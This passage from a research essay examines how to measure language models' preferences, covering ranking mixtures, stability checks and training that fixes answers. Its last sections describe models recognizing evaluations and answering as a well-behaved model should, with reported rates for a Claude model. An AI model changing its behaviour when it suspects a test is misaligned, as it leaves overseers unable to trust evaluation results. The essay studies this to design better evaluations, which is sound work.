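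In the team's statistical model, the language model draws one of up to five rankings, some more likely than others, and then chooses between the options according to that ranking's scores, with the coin-flip term included. Because extra parameters can improve the fit by themselves, the team fitted the statistical model to four fifths of the pairs and used it to predict the choices in the remaining fifth. In most cases, the statistical model predicted these choices at least as well as a single ranking did. The largest gains were for moral dilemmas and for questions about which isotope has the longer half-life.

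Several rankings don't necessarily mean several sets of values. The team also found multiple rankings for matters of fact, such as half-lives and the populations of American cities. DeepSeek-R1 14B placed Denver 41st among 50 cities in its main ranking, but third in two others. Here the statistical model seems to have found a recurring mistake. The same could happen with preferences, for instance if a language model sometimes misreads an outcome.

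The number of rankings is also uncertain. In simulated data, the method recovered up to four rankings well but did worse with five. It estimated nearly five for DeepSeek-R1 14B on the moral dilemmas and only one for Gemma 4 31B. Chawla and colleagues acknowledge that errors affecting several comparisons at once could look like multiple rankings, and that they have no independent evidence that the rankings exist inside the models.

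Asking about many pairs in the same conversation could test whether the model draws a ranking at the start and keeps it, or draws a new one for each question. If it keeps one ranking, choices within a conversation should be less circular than choices pooled across conversations. If it draws a new one each time, they should be just as circular. Seeing its earlier answers may also make the model's later answers more consistent with them, so the researcher would also need conversations that begin with randomly assigned answers.

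A mixture of rankings could also explain some menu effects. A neutral option might mostly draw runs that would have followed one ranking, leaving the others overrepresented among the remaining answers, and a default might make one ranking more likely. Fitting the mixture separately for each menu could show whether the rankings stay the same while their shares change, but this would take many more answers, and the method already needs repeated comparisons of every pair.

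### Steady answers that training supplies

A format can give steady readings because it always draws the same trained answer. In the test by Khan and colleagues, GPT-4o answered "No preference" for every pair of countries. It might keep giving that answer however the order and wording were changed, but this would still be no evidence about how the model would act if it had to allocate something scarce between countries.

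Training can also produce a steady ranking. When Buchanan and Foster trained Llama 3.1 8B to ignore irrelevant options, they also penalized it for letting an option's position affect its choices. Given two identical portfolios, the trained model picked the first 49.9% of the time. Its preference passed nearly every test of stability because the researchers had trained it to. The preference is still real in the sense that it guides the model's choices between portfolios. But a researcher unaware of the training could easily take its steadiness as a sign that the model had formed the preference by itself, or would apply it outside the training format.

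Every stability test should include a change that ought to alter the answer. Ren and colleagues checked that each model still responded to the user's attitude to risk in choices about risk. Telling the models which colors the user liked kept that attitude from influencing color choices, but in Qwen3 32B, stating one of the two possible color preferences also reduced the response to risk to 82% of its usual size. The researchers would have missed this reduction if they had looked only at the color choices.

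GPT-4o's choice between the car and the money could serve the same purpose. If a new menu made the model answer "equal preference" at 1,000, 3,000 and 10,000 dollars, the readings would be perfectly steady but would miss the clear preferences that the forced choice found at the lowest and highest sums. If the model gave that answer only near 3,000 dollars, it would be much better evidence that the model valued the two options about equally.

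### When the menu looks like a test

Two lettered options and an instruction to reply with one letter look like an exam question, and an exit introduced as a "well-being check" looks even more like an experiment. A model that recognizes a test may answer as it thinks a well-behaved model should. Recent models often suspect that they are being tested. The UK AI Security Institute's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) describes a test in which, in 96% of cases, a pre-release version of Claude Mythos 5.2 considered that it might be in an alignment evaluation.

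A model's suspicion that it is being tested matters only if it changes what the model does. Anthropic looked for this in its automated safety tests by reading the model's internal states and having another model judge whether awareness of a test had shaped a concrete choice. The judge found such an effect in 43% of the transcripts for Mythos 5.2, compared with 32% to 36% for three earlier models. But cheema (2026) objects in *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* that Anthropic gives little or no estimate of how much this awareness changed the model's behavior, or in which direction. These rates come from safety tests and could be quite different for questions about preferences.

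Changing the options offered doesn't solve this problem and may hide it. If forced choice, expanded choice and a two-step question all look like tests, a model could give the same cautious answer to each, and the researcher would record high agreement between them. Some of the designs above also require asking more questions in the same conversation, which may make their purpose more obvious.

Placing the choice inside ordinary work should make it less noticeable. For example, an assistant with two equally urgent jobs has to start with one of them, so researchers can observe its choice without asking which it prefers. This design gives researchers somewhat less control, because realistic jobs differ in many ways at once, and the model may choose the one it thinks the user needs first. Swapping deadlines and descriptions between the jobs can rule out some of these explanations.

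Researchers can also vary how likely a model is to suspect a test. They could present the same pair of options as part of its work, as an unexplained question, and as a question openly labeled as research into its preferences. If the choices differ, suspicion is a likely cause, though the model may also take the label to mean that its own wishes count, as Claude Opus 4.6 may have done when Anthropic's welfare team was mentioned. If the choices are the same, suspicion may not affect them, or the model may have suspected a test all three times. Where researchers can read the model's reasoning or internal states, they can compare runs with and without signs of suspicion to help tell these explanations apart.
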